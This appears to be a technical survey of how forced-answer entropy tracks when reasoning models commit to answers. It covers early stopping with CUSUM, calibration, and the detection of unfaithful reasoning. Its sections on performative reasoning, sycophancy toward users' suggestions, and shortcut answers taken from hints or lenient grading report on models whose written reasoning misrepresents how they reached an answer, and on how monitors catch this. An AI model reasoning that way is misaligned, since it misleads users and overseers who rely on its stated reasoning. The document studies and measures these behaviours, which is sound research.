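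A model can start out uncertain even if its top answer never changes. If the probability of B rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.97 and B leads throughout, this rule puts the commitment point before the first sentence, but the fall in entropy shows that the reasoning removed most of the uncertainty. The rule has the opposite problem near a tie, where a drop in the leading answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a change of answer but barely affects the entropy.

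*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) combines the two ideas. It defines the commitment point as the first position, before the model states its answer, where the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and stays in the lead afterwards. This rule avoids both problems, but the researcher still has to choose the margin.

### Stopping the model early

A developer could save money by ending the trace once the model has settled on its answer. Rules based on the last change, or on a threshold held to the end, can't be used for this because they require the finished trace. The developer needs a rule that uses only the readings so far and doesn't end the trace because of a brief dip in entropy.

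Xu and colleagues use CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method from the 1950s for detecting a change in a sequence of measurements. It needs the distribution of entropies in each phase, which they estimated from 100 Bespoke-Stratos problems. For each new entropy H, they compute

Z = ln [f₁(H) / f₀(H)]

where f₁(H) is how likely that value is in the low phase and f₀(H) is how likely it is in the high phase. Z is positive if the reading looks more like the low phase. They then update a running total, which starts at zero:

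S = max(0, S + Z)

When S reaches a threshold h, the trace ends and the model gives its answer. S cannot fall below zero, so a long period of high entropy doesn't create a deficit that later readings must offset.

If entropies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both phases, and a mean of 1.0 in the high phase and 0.1 in the low phase, then Z simplifies to 5.5 − 10H.

| Step | Entropy H | Z | S |
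|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.0 |

With a threshold of 5, the rule stops the model at the fifth step. A rule that stopped at the first step with entropy below 0.5 would have ended the trace at the second step, just before the entropy rose to 0.9.

#### Why the savings are modest

In theory, if the readings are independent and the model stays in the high phase, CUSUM with threshold h takes at least eʰ readings on average to stop it by mistake. That is 148 readings for a threshold of 5 and more than 10¹⁵ for a threshold of 35. Xu and colleagues needed thresholds of 35, 65 and 125 for their three models, so the theory is evidently a poor guide to the threshold here. Consecutive prefixes share most of their text, so their entropies are far from independent. Xu and colleagues also set the thresholds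 high on purpose, because they found that accuracy kept improving for about 20 steps after the change.

The drawback is a long delay. In the example above, S grows by an average of 4.5 per reading in the low phase, but in the three real models it grows by only 0.87 to 1.31 because the two phases overlap much more. S therefore takes about 40 to 95 readings, or 5,000 to 12,000 tokens, to reach the threshold. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the expected delay is about 12,200 tokens, but only about 8,500 remain after a change halfway through an average trace. The rule would often not stop this model at all, which fits its small saving of 5.6%.

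Xu and colleagues compared CUSUM with DEER and DynaSoR, the two methods Koh and colleagues used to interrupt their models. The results are averages over the three models on AIME24, AIME25 and GPQA Diamond.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 64.3% | 13,814 | |
| CUSUM | 63.1% | 12,413 | 10.1% |
| DEER | 59.8% | 12,558 | 9.1% |
| DynaSoR | 58.7% | 12,608 | 8.7% |

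Xu and colleagues give the saving as 11.1%, but their figures for the three models average 10.1%. CUSUM saves slightly more tokens than the other methods and loses much less accuracy. In a timing test on AIME25, it reduced the running time from 504 to 419 seconds, so the extra forced answers took less time than they saved.

The comparison may overstate CUSUM's advantage. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA Diamond, DynaSoR got only 19.3% right. That is worse than random guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in the set-up. If DynaSoR had matched the 38.4% that complete traces scored there, its overall average would be 60.8%. DEER also did better when another group tested it. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 by about 0.8 percentage points on the same three benchmarks,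 compared with 2.0 in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

CUSUM detects when the answer has settled, whether or not it is right. On AIME25, it stopped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B about 13% early on traces that would have ended correctly, and 4.3% of those answers became wrong. On traces that settled on a wrong answer, it saved 20% of the tokens and the answers stayed wrong. It did less well on some other tasks, such as LiveCodeBench questions about a program's output, where Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 used 9.6% fewer tokens but its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 86.6%.

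#### Easier questions and other stopping rules

Savings can be much larger when the questions are easy for the model. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 at points where the next-token entropy was high. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four saved 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. They cut finished traces, so the results show how much a stopping rule could save, but not whether one could find the right place to stop while the model is still writing.

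DEER's results also vary widely. *TRACES* (2026) reports savings of 26% to 73% with two models, and accuracy losses of 0% to 12.1%. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER also requires them to produce their closing tag after the trial answer. Without this condition, accuracy on MATH-500 was lower. A stopping rule based on low forced-answer entropy could likewise stop an overconfident model too early.

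*interwhen* (2026) compared DEER with a rule that stops after the same answer has appeared k times in a row, and with Wang and colleagues' entropy rule. The comparison used the setting for each model and benchmark that saved the most tokens without lowering accuracy. With Phi-4-Reasoning on five benchmarks, the repeated-answer rule saved between 2% and 17% of tokens, DEER between 1% and 51%, and the entropy rule at most 3%. The entropy rule uses entropy over the whole vocabulary, so its poor result doesn't show that entropy over the permitted answers would do as badly.

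Datta and colleagues decide when to stop a model's reasoning without forcing an answer. They train a linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence to predict whether an answer forced at that point would match the final one. With Qwen3-4B, this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. On numeric questions, it saved 1,000 tokens and lowered accuracy by about 4%.

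Xu and colleagues also use CUSUM to combine a model's answers when it attempts the same question many times. They replace the simple majority vote with one that weights each trace's answer by its final value of S, so traces that settled firmly count for more. With 64 traces per question, this improved Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507's accuracy on AIME25 by 3.33 percentage points, which is one of the benchmark's 30 questions.

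## Comparing the entropy with what the reasoning says

The text of a trace and the forced-answer entropy are both evidence of how settled the answer is at a given point, and they can disagree. If we class the text as hesitant or decided and the entropy as high or low, there are four combinations:

| | High entropy | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant text | Open answer, and the text shows it | Settled answer behind hesitant text |
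| Decided text | Open answer behind decided text (hidden uncertainty) | Settled answer, and the text shows it |

The bookshelf puzzle mostly falls in the two cells where the entropy and the reasoning agree. They disagree on the virus question, because the answer is already settled while the text still appears to examine the options.

To use the table, it is better to ask a reader which answer the text favours and how firmly than to count hedging words. Jiang and colleagues found that "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems" were common among the 5% of tokens with the highest next-token entropy in each trace. But that entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, so a trace full of these words may still have a settled answer.

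### A settled answer behind hesitant text

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing what looks like step-by-step work, without revealing that confidence. In a shorter account of the research, they add that the term does not imply deception.

They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU general-knowledge benchmark, and from GPQA Diamond. They used three methods to predict the model's final answer at the same points in each trace: forcing an answer, applying a probe to the activations so far, and having a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far. They told the monitor not to solve the question itself, to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet lean towards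 an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, forced answers and probes were accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues compare how quickly each method's accuracy rises along the trace. The table gives the average difference in slope.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
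|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the slopes are per full length of trace, the average slope is the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy. The first figure would then mean that the monitor's accuracy rose by about 42 percentage points more than the probe's. A constant gap between the two would score zero even though the text would be uninformative throughout, so the accuracy curves are worth reading alongside the table. The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B, whose figures on GPQA Diamond are still about half those on MMLU-Redux.

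Some of the gap comes from the instructions to the monitor. A reader who was free to solve an easy question could often predict the model's answer before reading any of the trace. The experiment therefore measures when the model commits to an answer in the text, not how early a well-informed reader could guess it.

The measured amount of performative reasoning also depends on how it is defined. Parekh and Goyal, who count reasoning after the first correct forced answer as unnecessary, report a rate of 1.6% on MMLU-Redux before their training and 52.7% on tool-use tasks. They also used a different model, so the two studies' figures do not contradict each other, but they are not interchangeable.

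How hard a question is for the particular model seems to matter more than which benchmark it comes from. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In the larger of these models, the probe could generally predict the final answer earlier, and the gap between probe and monitor was wider. A small model may have to reason through a question that DeepSeek-R1 can answer from memory.

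If the text after the answer settles is unnecessary, removing it should barely affect accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, it saved 33% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

Two of their examples show why the small loss matters. In the first, the question is what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B is above 90% before the trace begins, yet the model writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. In the second, the question is what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in B, the answer under Python 2 rules, rises to 90%. At step 38 the model writes that the versions differ, and both the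 text and the probe switch to C. Anyone who had judged the second trace at its 90% point would have called the rest performative, even though it corrected the answer.

#### What happens at "wait" moments

Words such as "Wait" would be especially misleading if models wrote them when nothing was in doubt. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation. They then selected the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, that was 215 of 522 traces.

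These turning points occurred 2.0 times per hundred steps in the high-confidence traces and 4.5 times in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6. According to the paper's abstract, turning points appear "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but a roughly twofold difference is much weaker than that. If the two groups of DeepSeek-R1 traces contained the same number of steps, nearly a third of the turning points would be in traces where the probe's confidence never dropped below 90%.

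It is even less clear whether reconsiderations happen close to changes in the probe's prediction. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, they were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large change as elsewhere. The pattern did not appear on GPQA Diamond, the results for GPT-OSS-120B were mixed, and the findings depended substantially on the choice of window and threshold. "Wait" is therefore modest evidence that the answer was unsettled at some point in the trace, but very weak evidence that it is unsettled at that sentence.

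Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted the answers that models propose in their traces. They tested three models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. In 84–89% of traces, the model proposed only one answer, but proposed it five to nine times on average. A word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" immediately followed at least half of the proposals before the last one.

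Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that this rechecking isn't entirely a matter of style. They found a direction in the activations that separated high from low reported confidence, then shifted the activations along it from a mid-trace proposal onwards. Shifting towards high confidence shortened the traces by about 1,300 tokens and removed about four proposals. Shifting towards low confidence added as many as about 2,500 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed little in either case. The model's tendency to recheck an answer therefore depends on something related to confidence, even when the answer stays the same.

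### Answers that researchers can read before the reasoning begins

An answer that is already settled at the first sentence of the reasoning may have been determined by the question alone. Results for EF-32B in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* suggest this happens with questions about future events. The model's forced answer before any reasoning matched its usual free answer on 67% of test questions and on 64% of a set of news questions from late 2025.

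The baseline for these figures is how often two batches of ten free answers have the same most common answer, which can change from batch to batch when a question is uncertain. If two batches matched on 75% of questions, for instance, a rate of 67% would mean that reasoning had little effect on the choice of answer, but if they matched on 98%, the same rate would mean that reasoning changed the answer on many questions.

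Free reasoning was 1.9 percentage points more accurate than forced answers on the test questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and concentrated probability on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* also divides the 302 test questions into thirds by the entropy of the answers before reasoning, computed from the eight most probable answers.

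| Entropy before reasoning | Right if forced | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 54% | 56% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% |
| Highest third | 9% | 13% |

Each third has only about 100 questions, so gains of two and four points are too close to rank. But in the top row, settled answers were still wrong nearly half the time. The bottom row shows that more reasoning may not help even when entropy is high, since the model may lack the facts it needs. The correct answer appeared in the prompt for only 5% of the high-entropy questions.

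None of this shows whether the traces read as undecided, and a claim of mismatch also requires that they do. A separate experiment on the smaller EF-8B compares the text with the forecast more directly. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases, this moved the model's stated probability by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the full prompt. They measured changes in the reasoning by the overlap of words and characters, which could miss a small but important edit.

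Probes can also predict a model's answer before the reasoning starts, without a forcing suffix. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", subtracted the average for questions the model answered "no" from the average for questions it answered "yes", and used the resulting direction to predict the model's answers to new questions.

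| Task | Probe's AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Judging whether social behaviour is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 |
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

Logical deduction is also where reasoning helped most, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, for example, from 65.4% to 89.6%. This resembles the pattern in Boppana and colleagues' results, where researchers can read a model's answer earlier when the model needs the reasoning less.

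However, an answer that a probe can predict in advance can still change. Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced each reasoning trace with one that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, every model followed the faulty reasoning and changed its answer more than half the time, even though it didn't need the reasoning to answer.

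Cox and colleagues also steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case, the output supported the new answer with the made-up claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the researchers changed the activations at every token after the prompt, so the experiment does not show that the state before the reasoning determined the answer. When they tried the same method on a reasoning model, few answers flipped with either direction.

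### An open answer behind decided text

Hidden uncertainty is the more dangerous mismatch for someone who relies on the text, because a trace that sounds certain gives them no reason to check further. It is also harder to detect by forcing an answer, because once a trace states that the answer is B, the model can give B a higher probability just by repeating what it has written. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes this effect in models that answer questions about pictures. Reasoning raised the probability of their answers, whether or not they were correct, because the models stuck to what they had already written.

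The text and the entropy are therefore not independent evidence. Low entropy just after a stated conclusion may show only that the model can read that conclusion. Forcing an answer immediately before the conclusion as well is a useful check. If the entropy is high there and drops to zero after one sentence that adds no new reasoning, the model may have picked an answer without resolving its uncertainty.

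#### Traces that give way to the user

The closest evidence of hidden uncertainty comes from a task on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Ivanova and colleagues took accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit and asked Qwen3-32B whether the writer was in the wrong. They ran the model on each account 50 times with a neutral question and 50 times with a suggestion such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think".

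They labelled a trace sycophantic if it gave the suggested answer, that answer's share was below 15% without the suggestion, and the suggestion raised the share by more than 30 percentage points. For comparison, they used traces that gave the usual answer, from accounts where the suggestion moved the share by less than 5 points.

The sycophantic traces had higher average entropy throughout, though the two groups overlapped. Entropy alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.83, which Ivanova and colleagues call competitive with their best methods. (They describe this as an out-of-distribution result in the text but not in the caption of the graph, so it is unclear whether it refers to the Reddit conflicts or to a second dataset about sarcasm.)

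They present this result as a warning about the dataset. A small push can change an unsure model's answer, and their labels don't show whether an answer changed because of such a push or because the model has a special tendency to please the user. Suppose a suggestion multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by seven, whatever the account.

| Share of suggested answer without the suggestion | Share with it | Increase | Label |
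|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 53% | 39 points | Sycophantic |
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.9 points | Not sycophantic |

The suggestion has the same effect on the odds in both rows, but the first answer was closer to changing. A detector could score well on such data by measuring uncertainty, without finding anything specific to sycophancy. To separate uncertainty from sycophancy, researchers could match accounts by their entropy under the neutral question and then test whether entropy still distinguishes the groups.

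The result also doesn't show that the text concealed the uncertainty. In Ivanova and colleagues' sycophantic example, the model writes that it is "a bit torn" before it answers A, so the trace belongs in the cell where hesitant text matches high entropy. But the text never mentions the user's opinion, which influenced the answer.

#### Why entropy does not identify unusual answers

Another of Ivanova and colleagues' tasks, which removes the differences between questions, is to tell from a single trace whether its answer is the less common one for that question. They ran Qwen3-32B at least 200 times on each of a set of questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept those where the less common answer came up 10–33% of the time. They then took 15 traces with the common answer and 15 with the less common one from each question, matched for length.

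A classifier that used the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each trace's entropy scored about 0.25. The score is the share of rare answers classified correctly multiplied by the share of common answers classified correctly, so random guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The best method scored about 0.5 on the same kind of questions.

This contrast may help explain the 0.83. The sycophantic and non-sycophantic traces came from different accounts, so a measure of the model's uncertainty about each account could separate them. In the atypical-answer task, both groups came from the same questions, and entropy no longer helped. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the tasks also differ in other ways. Entropy also does not show which answer a trace favours.

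*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the reasoning steps that help to predict the answer with the steps that support it in meaning. The less these agreed, the higher the entropy of the final answer tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. The same measure taken over the whole trace had no clear relation to answer entropy. These results concern the model's final answer, not an answer forced partway through, but they are still a reason not to assume that unfaithful reasoning always goes with early certainty.

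### Early certainty from a shortcut

A hint can also have the opposite effect on entropy from the one in the sycophancy data. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for shortcut reasoning, in which a trace reads like a derivation but the model has taken its answer from somewhere else. Their measure, the Distributional Answer Commitment Score (DACS), is the negative entropy of the next token after a forced answer tag. They calculate it after each step and take the area under the curve, so a trace scores highly if its answer is settled early and stays settled.

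DACS uses the entropy over the whole vocabulary, so its values are not comparable with an entropy over four options. It has the advantage of not requiring the correct answer. In one of the mathematics tests, a score based on the probability of the correct answer had an AUROC of only 0.100, because the models had learned a shortcut to wrong answers. DACS had an AUROC of at least 0.904 on the same test.

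Zhang and colleagues used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and created shortcuts in three ways:

- They stated the answer in the prompt and attributed it to a Stanford professor.
- They trained the models on questions with the answer hidden in the prompt, for example as the question's index number.
- They trained the models with faulty marking, which for mathematics also accepted any multiple of five.

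For the two kinds of hint, a trace counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. For faulty marking, a trace counted as a shortcut if its answer passed the faulty check but failed a proper one. The comparison traces passed without the help of a hint or loophole.

The table gives the range across the three models. TRACE is an earlier method that samples eight answers at each step. The monitor is GPT-4o, which read the finished reasoning. F1 combines the share of flagged traces that were shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the method flagged.

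| Setting | DACS, AUROC | TRACE, AUROC | DACS, F1 | Monitor, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.70–0.81 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.63–0.66 |
| Mathematics, hidden hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Mathematics, faulty marking | 0.90–0.95 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.60–0.62 |
| Code, stated hint | 0.64–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Code, hidden hint | 0.69–0.77 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 |
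| Code, faulty marking | 0.70–0.77 | 0.68–0.76 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.38–0.52 |

DACS is about as accurate as TRACE on mathematics and somewhat more accurate on code, and it runs 11 to 18 times faster because it needs no sampling. All the methods did worse on code. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the longer answers in code, which are harder to judge from an estimate of the answer distribution.

The comparison with the monitor is less informative than it looks. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold for DACS on a validation set but used the monitor's verdicts without adjustment. If half the traces were shortcuts, a rule that flagged every trace would have an F1 of 0.67, higher than the monitor's score in every row. The monitor was also GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model might do better.

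Low entropy early in the reasoning shows that the model had an answer available, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning was fake. When the prompt states the answer, a model forced to answer early can copy it even if it would have gone on to solve the problem properly. This may be why the stated hint was the hardest shortcut to detect in both subjects. With faulty marking, every shortcut trace has a wrong answer and every comparison trace has a right one, so DACS may partly be detecting whether the answer is right rather than whether the model took a shortcut.

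The influenced traces have higher entropy in the sycophancy data, but here they have lower entropy early on. The direction probably depends on how unsure the model would have been without the hint and how precisely the hint specifies the answer. For example, a professor's exact answer can make the model nearly certain when it would otherwise have spread its guesses widely, while a user's mild opinion can turn a fairly firm judgement into an even split. So neither high nor low entropy is a general sign that something outside the reasoning has influenced the answer.

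### Other explanations for a mismatch

When a model's answer is settled but its text sounds hesitant, the most common reason is that the question is easy. The model can already answer it but still writes in the style it learned in training. Boppana and colleagues point out that this training mostly rewards correct final answers, so it does little to encourage brevity or stating a conclusion early. A long trace on a simple question may therefore reflect only this learned style.

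The suffix can produce either mismatch. Entropy may be low because the suffix prompts a guess or because the model prefers one letter. Researchers can check for a letter preference by reordering the options. A forced answer can also be less settled than the model's other behaviour suggests. In Boppana and colleagues' tests of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became worse at predicting the final answer in the second half of the trace, but the probe's predictions did not. The same weakness in forcing could cause high entropy late in a trace.

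A monitor can also misread the text in both directions. An overcautious monitor will label a trace undecided when its conclusion is clear to a person. Another may read "statement A is correct" as a decision for option A when the question asks for the false statement. The text can also express certainty about something other than the option. If a trace establishes the order of the books but not yet which statement fits that order, it will sound certain while the probabilities for the letters are still spread out because a step is unfinished, not because of hidden doubt.

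Finally, a model may really be checking an answer it has already settled on. If the aim is to be right as often as possible and there is no penalty for using more tokens, it makes sense to continue even at 90% confidence, as Boppana and colleagues acknowledge. The check worked in the Python example, and in 11–16% of the traces in Cheng and colleagues' study the model proposed more than one answer. To distinguish checking from display, a researcher can insert an error in the settled part of the trace, let the model continue, and record how often it detects the error and changes its answer. If it never does, the later text is probably not a real check.

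### How to test a claim of hidden uncertainty

Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with a monitor at the same points, but they were looking for settled answers behind undecided text. The reverse claim needs evidence that the text really reads as decided, that the high entropy does not depend on the suffix, and that the outcome is still open. This procedure covers all three:

1. **Rate the text blind.** Choose the cuts before looking at any entropies. Show raters the question and the prefix, and ask which option the text favours and how firmly, with "none" as a permitted reply. Include prefixes with high and low entropy in random order. Use at least two raters and report how often they agree. If a language model does the rating, have people check a sample.
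2. **Repeat with other suffixes.** Select candidates with one suffix and confirm them with others. Anyone who searches hundreds of readings for the highest entropies will find some that are high only because of the wording. The correlation of 0.62 between suffixes in Ivanova and colleagues' test shows that this is a real risk. Check the outside mass too.
3. **Resample continuations.** Let the model continue freely from the same prefix, perhaps 50 times, and count how often it ends on an answer other than the one the text favours.
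4. **Compare with matched controls.** For each candidate, find a prefix from another trace on the same question that is about as long and reads as equally decided, but has low entropy. Resample from that as well.

The third step distinguishes two cases that look the same until then. If nearly all the continuations end on the answer the text favours, the final answer was settled even though the forced answer was uncertain, as in the half-finished sum. If they end on several answers, a reader of the text would have been wrong to think the final answer was settled. Even if all fifty continuations agree, the model could still have up to about a 6% chance of ending on a different answer.

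The fourth step deals with the problem in the sycophancy data, where the groups came from different questions. Suppose that 30% of continuations from the high-entropy prefixes abandon the answer the text favours. If 28% of continuations from the controls also do so, the model often abandons its favoured answer to these questions regardless of entropy, and the measurement adds almost no information beyond the text. If only 4% of those from the controls do so, the entropy has revealed uncertainty that the raters could not see. The comparison should treat each question as one unit, because 50 continuations of one prefix provide little evidence about other questions.

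## Entropy, stated confidence and whether the answer is right

A model can have low forced-answer entropy and still be wrong, as when it settled on D in the book question. Stated confidence is a separate output, the percentage or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is, and it can also be inaccurate. To use either as a warning of mistakes, we have to test it on questions with known answers.

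### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. A score discriminates if it tends to differ between right and wrong answers. AUROC measures discrimination. For entropy, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one.

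Suppose three models answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 60 right.

| Model | Probability of its top answer | Entropy (nats) | Calibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.97 on every question | 0.17 | No | 0.5 |
| Calibrated | 0.60 on every question | 1.11 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Discriminating | 0.993 if right, 0.97 if wrong | 0.05 if right, 0.17 if wrong | No | 1 |

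The overconfident model has very low entropy on every question, but 40% of its answers are wrong. The calibrated model's probabilities match its accuracy, but we can't use them to find the 40 wrong answers. The discriminating model's entropy is as low as the overconfident model's, yet a threshold of 0.1 nats would pick out every error.

Temperature scaling can fix the overconfident model's calibration. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. T is chosen using questions with known answers. A T of about 3 lowers 0.97 to 0.60 and raises the entropy from 0.17 to 1.11 nats. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because every question still has the same score.

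A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Zhao calculated it from the token probabilities at each step of a trace and found that it rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The confidence scores at the first step all lay between 0.802 and 0.818, and their average hardly changed later, so the error is roughly 0.81 minus the accuracy. All 300 questions had a first step, but only 42 had an eighth, so the rise may reflect only lower accuracy on questions with long traces, rather than growing overconfidence within a trace.

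### Low entropy on right and wrong answers

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of a trace that predict whether its answer is right. They collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, using 300 questions from US mathematics competitions and all of GPQA Diamond.

To measure entropy, Feng and colleagues removed the last 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of a reasoning trace and added "I have thought long enough. Now let me conclude: the final answer is". They sampled eight answers at each cut and computed the plug-in entropy. On the mathematics questions, entropy fell as more of the trace was kept, and it did so similarly across models and levels of difficulty. It ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong, so they left entropy out of their main analysis.

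This is good evidence against treating low final entropy as a sign of a correct answer. It is weaker evidence that final entropy is useless, because it comes from comparing curves without computing an AUROC. Small differences between low entropies can still separate right answers from wrong ones, as they do for the discriminating model in the table.

The traces did contain information about correctness. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph, then measured the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning. For all ten models, traces with a lower share were more often right than other traces on the same question. Entropy also needs to be compared between traces on the same question, as with the sycophancy data.

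### Why reasoning can erase the error signal

*When Thinking Hurts* asked models 1,000 questions about objects in pictures. It also tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that writes no trace, and the comparison suggests that reasoning itself weakens the signal. The answer entropy is the next-token entropy averaged over the words of the answer after the full trace, not the entropy over "yes" and "no" alone. Each AUROC is for detecting wrong "yes" answers.

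| Model | AUROC, answer entropy | AUROC, entropy along the trace | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (no trace) | 0.899 | | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.492 | 0.647 | 34 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.716 | 0.759 | 35 |
| InternVL3-8B, only where it wrote a trace | 0.602 | 0.608 | 17 |

Answer entropy predicted wrong answers well in the Qwen version without a reasoning trace, with an AUROC of 0.899, but did no better than chance in the version that reasons. With 34 errors, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, so this drop is far too large to be noise. The gap between GLM's two figures could easily be noise.

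Unclear replies may also explain some of the fall. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions, while the version without a trace answered all of them. If the unclear replies came on the most uncertain questions, entropy would have less to detect in the remaining answers. The fall also depends on the task. On a harder set with visual illusions, edited images and charts, the same model's answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.662, compared with 0.764 for entropy along the trace.

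*When Thinking Hurts* attributes GLM's better result to its training but does not test this explanation. It also does not test GLM without reasoning, so reasoning may have made GLM's answer entropy less useful too, but from a higher starting point.

*The Cost of Reasoning* attributes the loss to implicit answer conditioning, its term for how models tend to stick to what they have already written. By the time the model answers, the token probabilities mostly measure whether the answer agrees with the trace. In one example, a model has to read a length of 2 inches from a picture. Its trace drifts towards 3 inches, and the probability of that wrong answer becomes higher than it was without reasoning.

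We can write this as an equation. Let A be the final answer to a question and Z the trace the model happens to write. Then

H(A) = H(A | Z) + I(A; Z)

The left side is the entropy of the final answers pooled over many traces. H(A | Z) is the average entropy that remains once we know the trace, and I(A; Z) is the mutual information between the trace and the answer. Suppose 60% of traces on the book question end by stating B and 40% end by stating D. The pooled entropy is 0.67 nats. Each finished trace already states its answer, so H(A | Z) is zero and I(A; Z) accounts for all 0.67 nats. This uncertainty is about which trace the model will write, so forcing an answer at the end of one trace cannot recover it.

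Sampling several complete reasoning traces can indicate whether an answer is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* sampled ten answers per question and measured the share that agreed with the majority. This score remained reliable when models reasoned before answering, and often improved, while scores based on the answer's token probabilities became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence rises with the length of its reasoning trace, while its chance of being right stays where it was at the first step. It assumes that the model picks a hypothesis at the start and that everything it writes afterwards tends to support that hypothesis. This assumption is too strong for models that sometimes correct themselves, but it describes the cases in which low final entropy is most misleading. *Multiple Choice Questions*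 (2025) found that reasoning before answering raised the probability of the option a model chose, especially when that option was wrong.

### Whether an earlier reading keeps the signal

If entropy at the end of the trace no longer indicates whether the answer is right, entropy measured before the model reaches its conclusion still might. *Think or Not?* (2025) reports that, even before any reasoning, answer entropy is lower on questions the model goes on to answer correctly. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) had models finish a trace from many intermediate points and pooled the answers. On AIME 2024, the entropy of these answers was lower for problems the model had solved, and this held for all three models tested.

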